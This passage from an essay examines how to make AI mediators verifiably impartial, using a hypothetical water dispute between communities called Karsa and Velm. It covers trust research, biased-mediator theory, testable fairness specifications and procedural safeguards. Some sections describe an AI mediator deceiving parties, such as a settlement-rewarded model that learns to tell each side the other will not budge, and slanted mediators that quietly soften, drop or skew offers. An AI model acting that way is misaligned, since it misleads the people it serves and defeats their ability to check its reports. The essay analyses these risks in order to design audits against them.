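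These were decisions about individuals, made by systems that could allocate jobs and money. In the second experiment, Claudy and colleagues told participants that the AI had no demographic preferences, whereas Karsa and Velm would have to find out for themselves whether their mediator had any. Evidence from disputes between groups is scarce. The closest comes from journalism, where Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2021) reported in *The Str(AI)ght Scoop* that presenting a news story as an AI's work can weaken the hostile media effect by reminding readers of the idea that machines are objective. Such trust would help the operator of a rigged mediator as much as the operator of an impartial one.

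Trust may also depend on how much the system does. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) describes a workshop where 12 students used an AI mediator called Spritz to work through a scripted disagreement. They valued it as a neutral party that organised the discussion and softened conflict. But its neutrality became more doubtful when they imagined future versions that would guide or challenge a team more actively. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier distinction between carrying messages and proposing terms.

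*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found that people were less willing to join a political discussion when an AI rather than a human did tasks such as summarising opinions, checking facts and detecting disruption. They also rated its quality lower on questions that included fairness and trust. The preregistered survey experiment had 1,850 participants, representative of the German adult population. Each read about six tasks from a list of twelve, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to humans. The penalty for using AI was smaller among people who saw AI as beneficial to society and larger among those who saw it as risky.

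Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that this survey did not test people's reactions to actual AI output. In the experiment by Hale and colleagues, the observers who preferred GPT-4's interventions did read real output but didn't know a machine had written it. Neither result predicts how Velm would react to a good summary it knew a machine had written. Attitudes may also have changed since the German survey in February 2025.

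### Why a biased mediator may be more believable

Some political scientists doubt that mediators should be impartial. Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, used game theory to argue that a party has most reason to believe bad news from a mediator on its own side. The mediator in Kydd's model privately knows how determined the opponent is, but it can only talk and cannot prove what it says.

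A simplified version with invented numbers shows why allegiance matters. Karsa is deciding whether to offer Velm 45 or 50 per cent of the water. To Karsa, a deal at 45 is worth 10 points, a deal at 50 is worth 6, and no deal is worth nothing. Karsa thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Velm is determined. A determined Velm would refuse 45, a flexible Velm would accept it nine times out of ten, and either would accept 50. Offering 45 is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 points on average, more than the 6 points guaranteed by offering 50. Karsa offers 45, and the talks fail 28 per cent of the time.

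A mediator who knows whether Velm is determined or flexible could help. If Karsa had accurate information, it would offer 50 to a determined Velm and 45 to a flexible one, and the talks would fail only 8 per cent of the time. But a mediator who cares only about reaching an agreement will always describe Velm as determined, because an offer of 50 never fails. Karsa can work this out, so it ignores what the mediator says.

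A mediator who shares Karsa's interests has no such reason to exaggerate. If Velm is flexible, offering 45 is worth 9 points to Karsa and offering 50 only 6, so the mediator will say that Velm is flexible. When this mediator does advise Karsa to concede, Karsa can believe the advice. A mediator who favours Velm would always recommend the higher offer and would be no more credible to Karsa than the one who only wants a deal.

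Some historical evidence favours biased mediators. Isak Svensson's *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (2007) studied civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. It found that mediators biased towards the government made a negotiated settlement more likely, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) found that biased mediators were also more likely to produce agreements with detailed provisions such as power-sharing. Svensson suggests that neutral mediators are so keen to stop the fighting that they may rush the parties into a weaker agreement.

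These comparisons are hard to interpret because mediators don't enter wars at random. A government may offer to mediate for an ally only when it thinks a deal is likely, which would make biased mediators look effective even if their bias contributed nothing. Bernd Beber addresses this problem in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (2012) and disputes the case for biased mediators.

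Kydd's argument applies to an AI mediator that tells one party how determined the other is when that party cannot check the claim, especially if the developer rewarded the model for reaching settlements. Such a model could learn to tell each party that the other will not budge, much as Kydd's agreement-seeking mediator does. It could do this without favouring either side, so impartiality alone would not make its warnings credible.

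The argument does not apply if Karsa can verify how the mediator reports what it knows. Karsa can give an AI mediator, but not a human one, two test cases, one with a flexible Velm and one with a determined Velm, and see whether its reports differ. If they do, and if Karsa can confirm that the same system is running in the real talks, it no longer needs to infer the mediator's honesty from its allegiance. A mediator that only drafts terms and never comments on anyone's determination also avoids the problem.

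The comparison has a more basic limit. A foreign envoy may have intelligence reports about the other side, but an AI mediator mostly knows what the parties tell it, and Velm has every reason to say that it is determined. The software also cannot promise aid or threaten to withdraw it, as a powerful ally can. Most of the historical case for biased mediators therefore does not apply to AI mediators. A party that wants advice from its own side can get it from a separate, openly partisan AI adviser and leave the shared mediator impartial.

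### What kind of proof could persuade

Whether a party feels fairly treated cannot be the test of impartiality, because a party may feel wronged by an impartial mediator or satisfied with a biased one. Feelings still matter, since a party that feels wronged may walk out, and its complaint may point to a real fault. But checking that complaint requires a test that a biased mediator would probably fail.

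Who runs the check should also matter. The audit described earlier passes 95 per cent of fair systems and 10 per cent of rigged ones. Suppose Velm thinks there is an even chance that the ministry controls the auditor and would get a pass 95 per cent of the time regardless. For Velm, a rigged system then has a 52.5 per cent chance of passing, and a pass moves Velm from even odds that the system is fair to only 1.8 to 1. If Velm could instead run its own cruder test, which passes 95 per cent of fair systems and 30 per cent of rigged ones, a pass would move it to 3.2 to 1, because Velm knows who ran the test.

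This is an argument from probability, and people may not behave accordingly. No experiment seems to compare a party's trust after running its own test with its trust after reading a certificate. One could give opposing groups the same mediator and randomly assign them to receive a certificate, read a joint review or test the system themselves. Some groups should get a rigged mediator instead. If their trust rose as much as everyone else's, the testing would be reassuring them without helping them detect bias.

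Even good evidence may not resolve distrust. Vallone and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies with conflicting results. Each side used the studies' flaws to dismiss only the findings it disliked, and the two sides ended up further apart. Velm could likewise find fault with any test the mediator passed, and Karsa with any it failed. Both communities should therefore write down the test and the pass mark before they see results.

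They should also test the mediator before it proposes any real terms. *For Me or Against Me?* hypothesises that people who receive a favourable decision rarely look closely at how it was made. If that is right, the community that likes the first draft will have little interest in checking the mediator, and the other will look like a sore loser if it asks for a check.

Finally, the negotiators have to convince people who were not in the room, and their word may not be enough. Maoz and colleagues found that Jewish "hawks", but not Jewish "doves", saw a proposal from Israel's own dovish government as relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries. An orchard owner who already thinks Karsa's council is weak may react the same way to terms the council recommends, however carefully it has checked the mediator.

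Publicity could make this worse. Krismer found an average hostile media effect of 0.71 for reports with a large audience and 0.20 for those with a small one. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and only three studies used small audiences. Still, it suggests that a summary the negotiators accepted in private could meet more suspicion once a newspaper published it.

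Each council therefore needs at least one check that it can explain at a public meeting. A signed certificate from a chip manufacturer may be sound evidence that most of the audience can't understand. A council could more easily hand out the mediator's proposals for two versions of an invented river dispute, identical except that the communities have changed places, and let people compare the terms. Karsa's council could tell its audience that its own growers wrote the case, and Velm's council could present a different case.

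## Writing impartiality as requirements that can be tested

A requirement that a mediator be fair can't be tested unless it states what to observe and which result counts as a failure. For example, before either of two councils in a dispute tests a mediator with two versions of an invented case, both need to agree on how large a difference between its proposals would count as bias.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a way to write testable requirements for neutral wording. The researchers interviewed senior experts about neutrality in AI answers and turned their views into a flowchart that sorts questions by type and applies different rules to each. Every rule has examples that pass and fail, and a test such as substituting one name for another. If the mediator writes that Karsa "insists" on 60 per cent while Velm "asks" for half, swapping the names makes the difference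 in tone easy to notice.

Requirements can be more exact for proposals about water. Karsa and Velm could write four of them as formulas: symmetry, equal accuracy, equal influence and proportional representation. Some of these conflict, so the councils will also have to decide which should take priority.

### Symmetry

Let c be a case, M(c) the mediator's proposal, and "swap" the operation of exchanging the names Karsa and Velm wherever they appear. Symmetry requires:

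M(swap(c)) = swap(M(c))

Exchanging the names in the case should exchange them in the proposal and change nothing else. The facts about the upstream and downstream communities stay the same, so in the swapped case Velm lies upstream, has 4,000 people and benefits from the 1974 agreement. If the mediator offers the upstream community 54 per cent when its name is Karsa and 51 per cent when its name is Velm, three percentage points depend on the name alone, and the mediator fails the test.

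A language model can answer the same case differently each time, so the requirement has to apply to averages over many runs. But a model can be neutral on average and still biased in a particular instance, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Because the two communities will sign only one agreement, they should also limit how often a single pair of proposals may differ by a large amount.

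Fisher and colleagues describe a requirement similar to symmetry, "uniform neutrality", which they write as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). The model M should give about the same answer to a question x whether it has information K or L about the person asking. They add that such a model may still give biased answers, as long as it gives them to everyone. Symmetry has the same gap, which worried Stulberg. A mediator that always awarded 55 per cent to the upstream community would pass every name swap.

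### Equal accuracy

A mediator that predicts what people will accept can harm one side just by understanding it less well. Tessler and colleagues argue that the Habermas Machine's predicted rankings should be equally accurate for everyone. Let acc(G) be the share of pairs of proposals for which the mediator correctly predicts which one a member of group G prefers. The councils could require:

|acc(Karsa) − acc(Velm)| ≤ 5 percentage points, and acc(G) ≥ 75% for each community

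The second condition is needed because a mediator that guessed at random would be right half the time for both communities and so have no gap. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language, or who struggle to put their views into words. If Karsa's growers send short notes in dialect and Velm's engineers send polished reports, the mediator might score 65 per cent for Karsa and 85 per cent for Velm. In the British experiments, a small, dated model trained on participants' own rankings predicted them better than a large general-purpose one, so a bigger model is not necessarily the remedy.

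Errors of equal size can still favour one side. In the water dispute, Karsa would accept as little as 50 per cent, and Velm would let Karsa have as much as 55. Suppose the mediator underestimates Karsa's minimum by three points and overestimates Velm's minimum by three. Its estimate of the range both sides would accept is then 47 to 52 per cent for Karsa. If it proposes the midpoint, 49.5 per cent, Karsa will refuse. The councils therefore need to check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

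### Equal influence and max-min agreement

Equal influence means that a group gains no weight from being larger. If every member of one group had ten identical twins, the mediator should still choose the same statement:

choice(10 × A, B) = choice(A, B)

A simple way to achieve this is max-min agreement, which scores a statement by its support in whichever group supports it least. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, then:

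max-min agreement of s = the smallest a(s, G) among all the groups

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used this measure with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders because they expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn people away. Suppose group A has 80 people, group B has 20, and the mediator has written two statements.

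| | Support in A | Support in B | Support overall | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 84% | 40% |
| Statement 2 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75% | 75% |

A majority count picks Statement 1, although most of B rejects it. Max-min agreement picks Statement 2. Averaging the two groups' percentages ignores their sizes, as max-min agreement does, but gives the less satisfied group weaker protection. If 60 per cent of B had agreed with Statement 1, its average would have been 77.5 per cent, higher than Statement 2's, but max-min agreement would still have picked Statement 2.

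This protection can favour a statement with less total support. If a third statement won over all 80 people in A and 14 of the 20 in B, its max-min agreement would be 70 per cent. It would lose to Statement 2, which has one more supporter in B but 20 fewer in A.

Giving each community equal influence contradicts one person, one vote. Velm has 9,000 people and Karsa has 4,000, so if the two communities have equal weight, each person in Karsa counts 2.25 times as much as each person in Velm. Karsa would welcome that, but Velm could reply that all 13,000 people have equal rights to water, and the formula cannot settle that disagreement.

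The result also depends on who counts as a group. Konya and colleagues treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, because a division into Israelis and Palestinians risked marginalising them. In the example above, suppose B consists of 15 townspeople and five fishers. Three townspeople and all five fishers support Statement 1, while all the townspeople and none of the fishers support Statement 2. If the fishers count as a separate group, max-min agreement is 20 per cent for Statement 1 and zero for Statement 2, so the rule selects Statement 1 instead of Statement 2 even though nobody's views have changed.

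### Proportional representation

A mediator often presents a list of options before settling on one, and a minority may want some part of that list. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard called justified representation to choosing which online comments to highlight. When n people will see a list of k items, the standard protects any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same item. At least one member of each such group must approve of something on the list. With 100 people and a list of five drafts, the threshold is 20, so group B qualifies if its members all approve of the same draft. A list with no draft that anyone in B approves of would then fail.

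This guarantee is weak, since one satisfied member is enough, but it can still conflict with max-min agreement. Revel and colleagues give an example with six people, three on each side, and three comments to choose. Only two of the six approve of the comments with the best support across both sides. The other two people on each side form a large enough group to deserve a comment (6/3 = 2), but they approve of none of those chosen. Choosing only comments that bridge the divide can therefore leave most people on both sides unrepresented.

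For a single text, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* recommends giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group T can block a statement s if:

share of possible drafts that everyone in T prefers to s > 1 − (size of T)/n

A group with 30 per cent of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. A statement passes the test if no group can block it. The Habermas Machine's Schulze method doesn't guarantee that the winning statement will pass, since a slight majority can override a minority.

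The weakness is that somebody decides which drafts count as alternatives. Group B, with 20 per cent of the people, can block Statement 1 only if everyone in B prefers more than 80 per cent of the drafts to it. If the mediator writes 100 drafts and everyone in B prefers 90 of them, B can block the statement. If the operator then has the mediator write 100 more drafts that B likes less than Statement 1, B prefers only 90 of 200, or 45 per cent, and loses its veto. The researchers accept that the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

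They also tested whether a language model could find common ground by its own judgement. Using simulated voters, they measured how far each text fell short of the veto standard, with 0 meaning that no group could block it. On abortion, a text written by a model that knew only the topic scored 0.01 with a mixed population but 0.28 with a conservative one. When the voters could veto drafts, the score was 0.001 for both populations. The voters were themselves language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a mediator's idea of a reasonable compromise will suit a town of orchard growers.

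### How the baseline decides the result

Symmetry has a long history in the theory of bargaining, which also shows how little it settles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect to gain from a deal. One of Nash's conditions was symmetry: if every available pair of gains is also available with the two people exchanged, both should gain the same amount. Together with two other conditions, that no alternative is better for both and that removing options nobody would have chosen makes no difference, this leaves only one solution. The parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains:

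(u_K − d_K) × (u_V − d_V)

Here u_K and u_V are what the deal is worth to Karsa and Velm, and d_K and d_V are what each has without a deal. Nash set this no-deal baseline at zero. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the "status quo".

Suppose the river provides 100 units of water in the dry season, 80 from streams on Karsa's land and 20 from streams on Velm's. If the communities cooperate on irrigation and storage, the same river is as useful as 120 units would be without cooperation, and each unit is worth the same to both. The product is then largest when they divide the extra 20 units equally, so each gets its baseline plus 10.

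| What each community has without a deal | Baseline (Karsa / Velm) | Nash's solution (Karsa / Velm) |
|---|---|---|
| Its share under the 1974 agreement | 60 / 40 | 70 / 50 |
| The water that enters the river on its own land | 80 / 20 | 90 / 30 |
| The natural flow, which Karsa may not reduce | 0 / 100 | 10 / 110 |
| Nothing until both agree | 0 / 0 | 60 / 60 |

A mediator could use any row and pass a party-swap test, yet Karsa's share ranges from 10 units to 90 across the rows. If Karsa had won its 60 per cent in 1974 by threatening to close the sluice, a symmetrical mediator that started from that agreement would preserve the result of the threat.

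The second and third rows describe real doctrines, which Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2026) call absolute territorial sovereignty and unlimited territorial integrity in *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers*. They study compromises in which each community keeps a fixed fraction of the water available to it and passes on the rest. If Karsa keeps three quarters of its 80 units, it has 60, which is its share under the 1974 agreement. If it keeps half, it has 40.

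One of their conditions, called "neutrality", requires that when all the water enters at one point, the community there gets the average of what those downstream receive. Combined with two other conditions, it leads to a rule that divides each community's water equally among itself and everyone below it. The rule gives 40 units to Karsa and 60 to Velm, so a mediator following a published definition of neutrality could take a third of Karsa's present water.

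A mediator that treated current agreements as settled would favour whoever has the water today, whether that side is upstream or downstream. *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (2024) found that the actual division of the Nile is much closer to leaving the flow intact for downstream countries than to letting each country keep its own water. Such a mediator would therefore help Egypt, which is downstream, just as it would help Karsa, which is upstream.

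### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible for an AI system. A moderate view is still a political position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. No one can confirm that a system is neutral either, because its makers' intentions are hidden and its consequences are uncertain. Konya and colleagues ran into the problem when they left the word "occupation" out of the description of their own project to be politically neutral. They acknowledged the word's legal significance and its importance to many participants, but some readers will still see the omission as a political choice.

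Fisher and colleagues nonetheless think neutrality is worth approximating, and propose eight ways to do it. These include refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, treating all users alike and disclosing biases. Each has drawbacks. Presenting all reasonable views, for example, requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and may make weak ones seem more credible than they are. Refusing would be a poor choice in the water dispute, because a mediator that refused to discuss the 1974 agreement would leave Karsa with its 60 per cent.

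In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality in a way that researchers can test. They first exclude any response if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The neutral response is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, |s₁ − s₂|. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues. On every issue, at least one response had average approval above 0.60 from both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. A response with one paragraph for each side came closest to the definition on 60 per cent of the issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10 per cent below their approval of a response arguing for their own side.

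This shows that opponents can approve of the same text, but not how much they would approve of a settlement. A score of 0.50 means neither approving nor disapproving, so 0.60 is mild approval. Reading a balanced paragraph also requires no sacrifice, whereas Karsa's growers would have to live with less water. Even so, some participants objected to seeing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side.

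Fisher and colleagues are probably right about neutrality in general, but Karsa and Velm need only a narrower standard that both accept for this dispute. A party-swap test doesn't require anyone to know the developer's intentions or predict the consequences. Their point about inaction is harder to answer, because every proposal has some baseline, and leaving it unstated usually favours the status quo.

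### Letting the parties choose the standard

Experts could choose the baseline, the groups and the thresholds, as in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, whose rules closely resemble the norms of government agencies and news organisations. But Velm may not want the ministry's norms. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that such design choices are unavoidable and should be explicit, so that people can judge whether they are legitimate and, where relevant, consent to them. If the two councils write the standard themselves, neither can later complain that an outsider imposed it.

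Karsa, the stronger party, could dominate this negotiation too, because it controls the sluice and can refuse any standard that doesn't start from the 1974 agreement. The councils may also end up arguing about the specification instead of the water. They can reduce both problems by leaving the baseline open and requiring the mediator to show how each proposal compares with each side's preferred starting point. They can also use invented rivers to agree on the tests before either knows which thresholds would help it. Stray and colleagues cite a similar idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Karsa and Velm already know their positions, so using invented rivers will work better for thresholds than for baselines.

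### A sample specification for the water dispute

The numbers below are illustrative. The communities' public positions are ten points apart, so a half-point limit on the effect of a name is a twentieth of that gap. A much tighter limit would reject fair mediators by chance unless the councils ran very many tests.

1. Settled facts. The mediator accepts the flow records that both councils have signed, the populations of 4,000 and 9,000, and Karsa's position upstream. It does not assume that the 1974 agreement still binds the parties or that it has lapsed.
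2. Baselines. Every proposal states what each community would gain or lose compared with a 60/40 division and with a 50/50 division.
3. Symmetry. Each council writes 100 invented river disputes. When the testers exchange the names, the average share proposed for the upstream community changes by no more than 0.5 percentage points. No more than 5 per cent of individual pairs differ by over 3 points.
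4. Wording. A reader from each community checks every summary by exchanging the names. The summary fails if both readers find a description that they would consider unfair to the other community.
5. Equal accuracy. The mediator correctly predicts at least 75 per cent of residents' choices between two proposals in each community, and the two figures differ by no more than 5 points. In invented disputes with known private limits, the midpoint of its estimated range for agreement is on average within 1 point of the true midpoint.
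6. Proportional representation. The councils draw 100 adults by lot from each community. When the mediator offers them a list of five options, any 40 people who all approve of the same draft must include at least one who approves of something on the list.
7. Equal influence. The mediator sends a final proposal to the councils only if at least 60 per cent of each community's panel approves of it. If several qualify, it sends the one with the highest max-min agreement. Rule 6 governs the list and this rule governs the final choice.
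8. Failure. If the mediator misses any threshold, it proposes no terms until it has passed a new round of tests. Neither council may change a threshold without the other's written consent.

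## Designing the procedure so that less has to be trusted

The specification for the water dispute lists what the mediator must get right, and the councils have to test every item. They can shorten that work by changing the procedure so that the mediator decides less out of their sight. For example, if both councils hold the ballots and know the counting rule, they can recount the votes themselves, and it no longer matters whether the counting software favours anyone.

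### What a slanted mediator could hide in each role

| Role | What a slanted mediator could do | What the parties would notice | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages | Soften, delay or drop an offer | Nothing, while they talk only to the mediator | Each side approves the exact wording, and both compare logs every evening |
| Summarising | Stress one side's points and omit the other's | The emphasis, if they look for it | Every sentence cites the submission it came from |
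| Proposing terms | Place each proposal near one side's limit | Nothing, as long as the terms beat no deal | Each side adds proposals of its own |
| Judging | Choose criteria that suit one side | The verdict and any reasons given | Both sides fix the criteria before submitting evidence |

People may miss a slant even when they read every word. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. In the larger of their two studies, groups talked for five minutes with no facilitator, with an AI that summarised, or with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as premature agreement. Neither AI significantly increased agreement. But groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising AI than with no facilitator,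 and 5.5 points less with the AI that stepped in.

The transcripts suggest that the AI facilitators kept restating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, and so gave them more weight. Participants still reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI shifted the money. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so their size needs confirming. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity, but if an operator did, that might also go unnoticed.

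### Making cheating unprofitable

Auctioneers pose a similar problem, because they often hear each bidder in private. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A winner who bid $100 and must pay $99 cannot tell whether another bidder offered $99 or the auctioneer invented the figure. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a deviation from the rules safe if what each participant sees has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if the operator has nothing to gain from any safe deviation.

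Suppose the ministry's mediator privately asks each community for its limit and promises to propose the midpoint. Karsa says it needs at least 50 per cent, and Velm says it would let Karsa have up to 55, so the midpoint is 52.5. If the mediator proposes 55 instead, neither community can tell that it broke its promise. Velm would see the same proposal if Karsa had asked for at least 55, and Karsa would see it if Velm had been willing to go to 60. The deviation is therefore safe for the mediator, and a ministry that favours Karsa would gain from it.

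If both councils instead write their limits on paper and open the envelopes together, anyone can work out the midpoint. Akbarpour and Li note that the problem becomes trivial when participants announce their bids publicly and simultaneously. But each community also reveals its limit, which will hurt it in later talks if this round fails. Cryptography sometimes makes it possible to check the arithmetic without revealing the numbers.

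Akbarpour and Li also prove that an auction that maximises the seller's revenue and charges only the winner cannot at once be credible, finish in one sealed round and make honest bidding the best strategy whatever others do. A first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, is credible and takes one round, but bidders gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction is credible and makes honest bidding the best strategy, but takes many rounds. It is credible even by telephone, because an auctioneer who invents a bid to raise the price risks the real bidder dropping out.

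Later work has both weakened and extended these results. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible when the seller has a private cost, because the seller can then manipulate the minimum price. The ministry might likewise have plans for the river that neither community knows about. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), however, describes auctions that use a public channel to achieve all three properties under certain assumptions about bidders.

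These theorems concern auctioneers who want revenue, so they do not carry over directly to mediation. The councils can still borrow the test. At each step they should ask what a dishonest operator could change while showing each side only what an honest operator might have shown it.

The rule that one person divides and the other chooses passes this test because it needs no mediator. Suppose the communities agree that they have equal claims to the dry-season water. Out of 100 points, Karsa values the June and July water at 70 and the August water at 30, while Velm values them at 40 and 60. Karsa does not know Velm's values, so it makes two bundles that it values at 50 points each. The first contains five sevenths of the June and July water, and the second contains the rest plus all the August water. Velm takes the second bundle, which is worth about 71 points to it.

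Now suppose a biased mediator tells Karsa what Velm values. Karsa can put all the June and July water in one bundle and all the August water in the other. Velm still takes the August bundle, which is now worth 60 points to it, and Karsa gets 70 points instead of 50. Velm loses 11 points because of the leak, but no leak could leave it with fewer than 50, because it can always take the bundle it prefers. The rule's weakness is its assumption that the two communities have equal claims. Karsa does not accept this, and the rule cannot settle the disagreement.

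### Drafting the options

Most disputes need more than one party dividing and the other choosing, so the parties may want a system that drafts texts, as the Habermas Machine does. Such a system's instructions can slant every draft. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traces a pro-life bias in contextual claims generated by the chatbot Grok to a single guideline in its instructions. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Publishing the instructions would help the parties find such a guideline, although they might not recognise it as the cause of the bias.

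The drafts can also be too alike. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing a diverse set of statements, beyond avoiding exact repeats. If every draft leaves out irrigation money, the draft that wins a fair vote will leave it out too.

The simplest remedy is to let each side add its own drafts to the list. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. In ten deliberations, it compared several ways of choosing a statement with a text that a model wrote in one attempt. When the agents wrote and ranked the candidates, one AI judge found the winner more representative than that text in 57 per cent of its clear verdicts, and a second judge did so in 88 per cent. When the system wrote the candidates and the agents only ranked them, the figures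 were 24 and 36 per cent, again counting only clear verdicts.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because the judges were language models and the agents had weeks to add statements. The agents' winning statements were also vague, scoring 2.3 and 1.6 out of 5 for how readily someone could act on them. A text by a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Karsa and Velm should therefore require every draft to state a share, an August minimum and who pays for irrigation. They could also cap the number of drafts from each side, so that neither can fill the list with its own.

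### Predicting what people want

A system that predicts votes may predict one side's views more accurately than the other's. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built AI stand-ins for Swiss lawmakers from two decades of parliamentary records and had them rate their parties' press releases. For the Social Democrats, these ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings based on the lawmakers' own later speeches. For the right-wing Swiss People's Party, the correlation was only 0.22. Gudiño-Rosero suggests several reasons, including more varied views among conservatives and uneven training data. Whatever the reason, a party whose views were predicted less accurately would lose influence.

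Collecting real votes instead of inferring them removes the problem. Revel and Pénigaud point out that platforms differ in how much they rely on real votes. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, collects some votes and infers the rest with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent, while the Habermas Machine infers every vote in its simulated election. Karsa and Velm plan to use panels of 100 people each, who could easily rank 16 drafts themselves.

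If the list is too long for that, the mediator can use predictions to shorten it and show each person the votes it predicted for them. Few people may check them, since only eight of 91 HABERMOLT users whose agents had submitted opinions on their behalf ever revised one. The councils could instead require each panel member to confirm or correct a few predictions before the count, and publish the predictions' error rate for each community.

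Adding statements late can also create votes that nobody cast. When someone adds a statement to HABERMOLT, the software inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings. In the water dispute, the list of statements should close before anyone votes.

### Counting the votes

Counting is the easiest stage to check, because the same ballots and the same rule always produce the same result. The operator should publish the counting code and the tie-breaking rule before the vote. An operator could still run that code on false ballots, so each council also needs a way to check the ballots.

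Publishing complete rankings would let a council check whether a panel member had obeyed its instructions. People can rank 16 drafts in about 21 trillion ways, so the council could tell the member to put the last ten in a particular order and later look for that order in the published rankings. The Schulze method needs only the totals for each of the 120 pairs of drafts. The operator can publish those instead, and a teller from each community can check them against the paper ballots.

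Votes can be counted correctly under a bad rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* describes a hypothetical model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. Because the Schulze method ignores duplicates, the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral ones.

### Revising the text

After the vote, the mediator revises the winning text in response to criticism. It could accept Karsa's criticisms and ignore Velm's, or add a clause that nobody requested. A marked copy that links each change to the criticism behind it would expose both. The links might be false, so the parties should occasionally test one with the check that Zaghouani describes, which is to remove the criticism, generate the text again and see whether the change disappears.

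The order of votes matters too. In the earlier example with seven voters, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If two statements are compared first and the winner then faces the third, an operator can choose the result by choosing the first pair. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between C and A. Repeatedly comparing an old text with its revision can have the same effect. The last ballot should therefore include every earlier winner and count them all together.

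In large groups, even a marked copy may be too long to follow. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in stages. People could check whether their own table's statement was accurate and see at which stage a point disappeared.

### What a final vote cannot repair

Even if the earlier stages use AI, the communities can end with a vote that uses none. They need paper ballots, a hand count and an option to reject everything and keep negotiating. The vote protects them from wrong predictions and from terms worse than no deal, but they cannot choose an option that was left off the ballot. Suppose the choice is between 55 per cent for Karsa, with irrigation money and an August guarantee, and the present 60 per cent with neither. Both communities would probably vote for 55, even though Karsa would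 have accepted 50 if it had been on the ballot.

The veto standard in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* addresses this gap by comparing the winner with every draft the system might have produced, including those nobody saw. The full version adds a tolerance, ε, to the share of drafts that a group's members must all prefer before they can block a statement.

Suppose the possible drafts differ only in Karsa's share and are spread evenly between 50 and 55 per cent. Each community has half the panel, so with ε at 0.1 it can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 60 per cent of the drafts (1 − 0.5 + 0.1) to that statement. Velm can block anything that gives Karsa more than 53 per cent, and Karsa can block anything that gives it less than 52 per cent. The 55 per cent deal therefore fails, even though it won the vote. If all 200 panel members agreed, they could block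 a statement by preferring just over 10 per cent of the drafts to it, so the test is best at finding missed options that everyone would have preferred.

The researchers prove that a simple procedure will probably find a statement that passes. The system generates drafts, and people chosen at random each strike out the one they like least until a single draft remains. The number of drafts needed does not depend on the number of people, but it is large. For ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 drafts. Generating a good statement is much easier than reliably identifying it, since about 30 drafts would be enough for the set to contain one with the same confidence.

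Far fewer drafts were enough in their experiments. For each of six political topics, they simulated 100 voters and 100 statements, but gave each voting method only 20 voters and 20 statements. They then calculated the smallest ε at which the method's choice would pass against all 100 statements, including the 80 it had not been given. A veto method related to the striking procedure averaged 0.0014 or less on every topic. Counting only first choices did worse than choosing at random on all six topics. On abortion, it averaged 0.087, compared with 0.061 for a random choice and 0.011 for the Schulze method.

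Karsa and Velm could run the striking procedure in a village hall with 20 drafts and 19 panel members drawn by lot. The result depends on who supplies the drafts, so each council should collect half of them from its own residents, without using the ministry's model.

### When the parties manipulate the mediator

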